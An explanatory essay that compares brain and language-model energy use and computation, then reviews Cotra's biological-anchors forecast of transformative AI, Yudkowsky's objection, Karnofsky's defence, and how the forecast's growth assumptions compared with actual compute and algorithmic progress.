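Comparing the energy that brains and machines use doesn't require a FLOP/s figure for the brain. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, which gives 6 joules per word. The 12 language models measured on Nvidia chips used clearly less energy per word, counting two tokens as one word.

The result depends on serving many users at once. A chip spends much of its energy reading the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each reading for every request in a batch. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

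m + k/b

where k is the energy to read the parameters, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the energy each token needs for itself. Suppose k is 10 joules and m is 0.1. A single user's token then takes 10.1 joules, but with 100 users each token takes only 0.2. A brain can't share its running costs with anyone. It also spends its 20 watts on seeing, moving and keeping its cells alive, so 6 joules is too high a price for the speech alone.

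Hidden reasoning shifts the comparison in the brain's favor. A model that writes 20 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer needs 21 times as much energy per visible token as one that answers directly. People also think before they speak, and the figure of 6 joules leaves that out as well. The comparison therefore shows that machines can produce text with about as much energy as a brain or less, at least in large batches. It can't be converted into a FLOP/s figure, because it doesn't show how much computation the brain does with its 6 joules.

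In 2025, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated from output alone that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. Olin-Ammentorp reports that similar rates apply to speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube.

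A system can do a lot of computation while producing little information, as language models do. When generating text at the speed of speech, Kimi K2 Thinking also produces fewer than 20 bits a second, assuming one bit per character, and it uses more than 20 billion FLOP per bit. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s and producing 10 bits a second would use 10^14 FLOP per bit. People's low information rate does explain why machines can easily keep up with them once the machines can produce the right output.

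### Cotra's forecast

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI will match people. Moravec's estimate in 1988 was 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

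Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a brain-like system. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors" (AXRP, 2021), tried to fill this gap by estimating the computation needed to train one. According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra used six "anchors". One was all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Another was the computation a single brain does from birth to the age of 32. Three more started from the brain's processing power and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much training a network of comparable size would need.

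The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP. However, human technology is often less efficient than nature, and Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

She then estimated how fast available computing power and algorithmic efficiency would grow, and calculated when somebody could afford the training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

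### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach. He argues that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph but know very little about the other two. An estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't supply either, because it describes only one design that evolution happened to find.

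Yudkowsky compares the argument to one about energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. AI uses energy completely differently from a brain, and he expects the same to be true of computation. He also gives reasons to think that a well-designed mind would need fewer operations than a brain. Neurons are slow, so a brain must do in parallel what a fast processor could do in sequence, and sequential steps can imitate parallel ones far more easily than the reverse.

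The energy analogy counts against using an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when AI must arrive. It is a weaker objection to treating the estimate as an amount of computing power that would be enough to do the brain's tasks, because that does not involve a claim about timing.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report on similar grounds. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he treats the estimate as a soft upper limit, because once people can afford to build AI by brute force, they will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, but she also thought other considerations pushed her estimates the opposite way, so she used the estimates as central guesses.

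Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply. An upper limit holds only if the brute-force method would work, which he doubted. He mostly expected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

### What happened next

Cotra's premises have held up better than the date she forecast. Astral Codex Ten's review of the forecast finds that AI kept improving as developers used more computing power and better algorithms, much as she had assumed. But she and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, expected effective computing power (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

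Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't aim at it directly. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Davidson's version originally gave a date of 2043 for human-level AI, and with the corrected growth rates it gives 2030.

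That result favors Yudkowsky in two respects. He had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and the forecast failed because of its number for the growth of knowledge. But knowledge proved easier to measure than he had suggested, and the new paradigm he expected had not appeared when Astral Codex Ten reviewed the dispute in 2026. The largest change the review identifies is that, from 2024, models used much more computation to reason before answering.

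Later models don't test his prediction about GPT directly, because developers changed the design and the training as well as the scale. One design change was mixture of experts, which lets Kimi K2 Thinking store a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion of them for each token. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave mixture of experts as an example of a new technique that could upset the forecast, though he said he didn't mainly expect it to succeed.

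Training the base version of Kimi K2 was a partial test of the lifetime anchor too. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 32 years. The resulting model could not do everything an adult can, so 10^24 FLOP of training was not enough with the methods of 2025. This fits Cotra's decision to adjust the figure upwards. A method that learned from as little data as a child does might still succeed with less computation.

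None of this is strong evidence for or against 10^15 as the figure for running a brain, because forecasts like Cotra's are not very sensitive to that figure. If training data must grow in proportion to the size of the model, a brain figure ten times too low makes the training estimate a hundred times too low. At the actual growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, the industry closes that hundredfold gap in about two years, whereas correcting the growth rates moved Davidson's date by 13 years.
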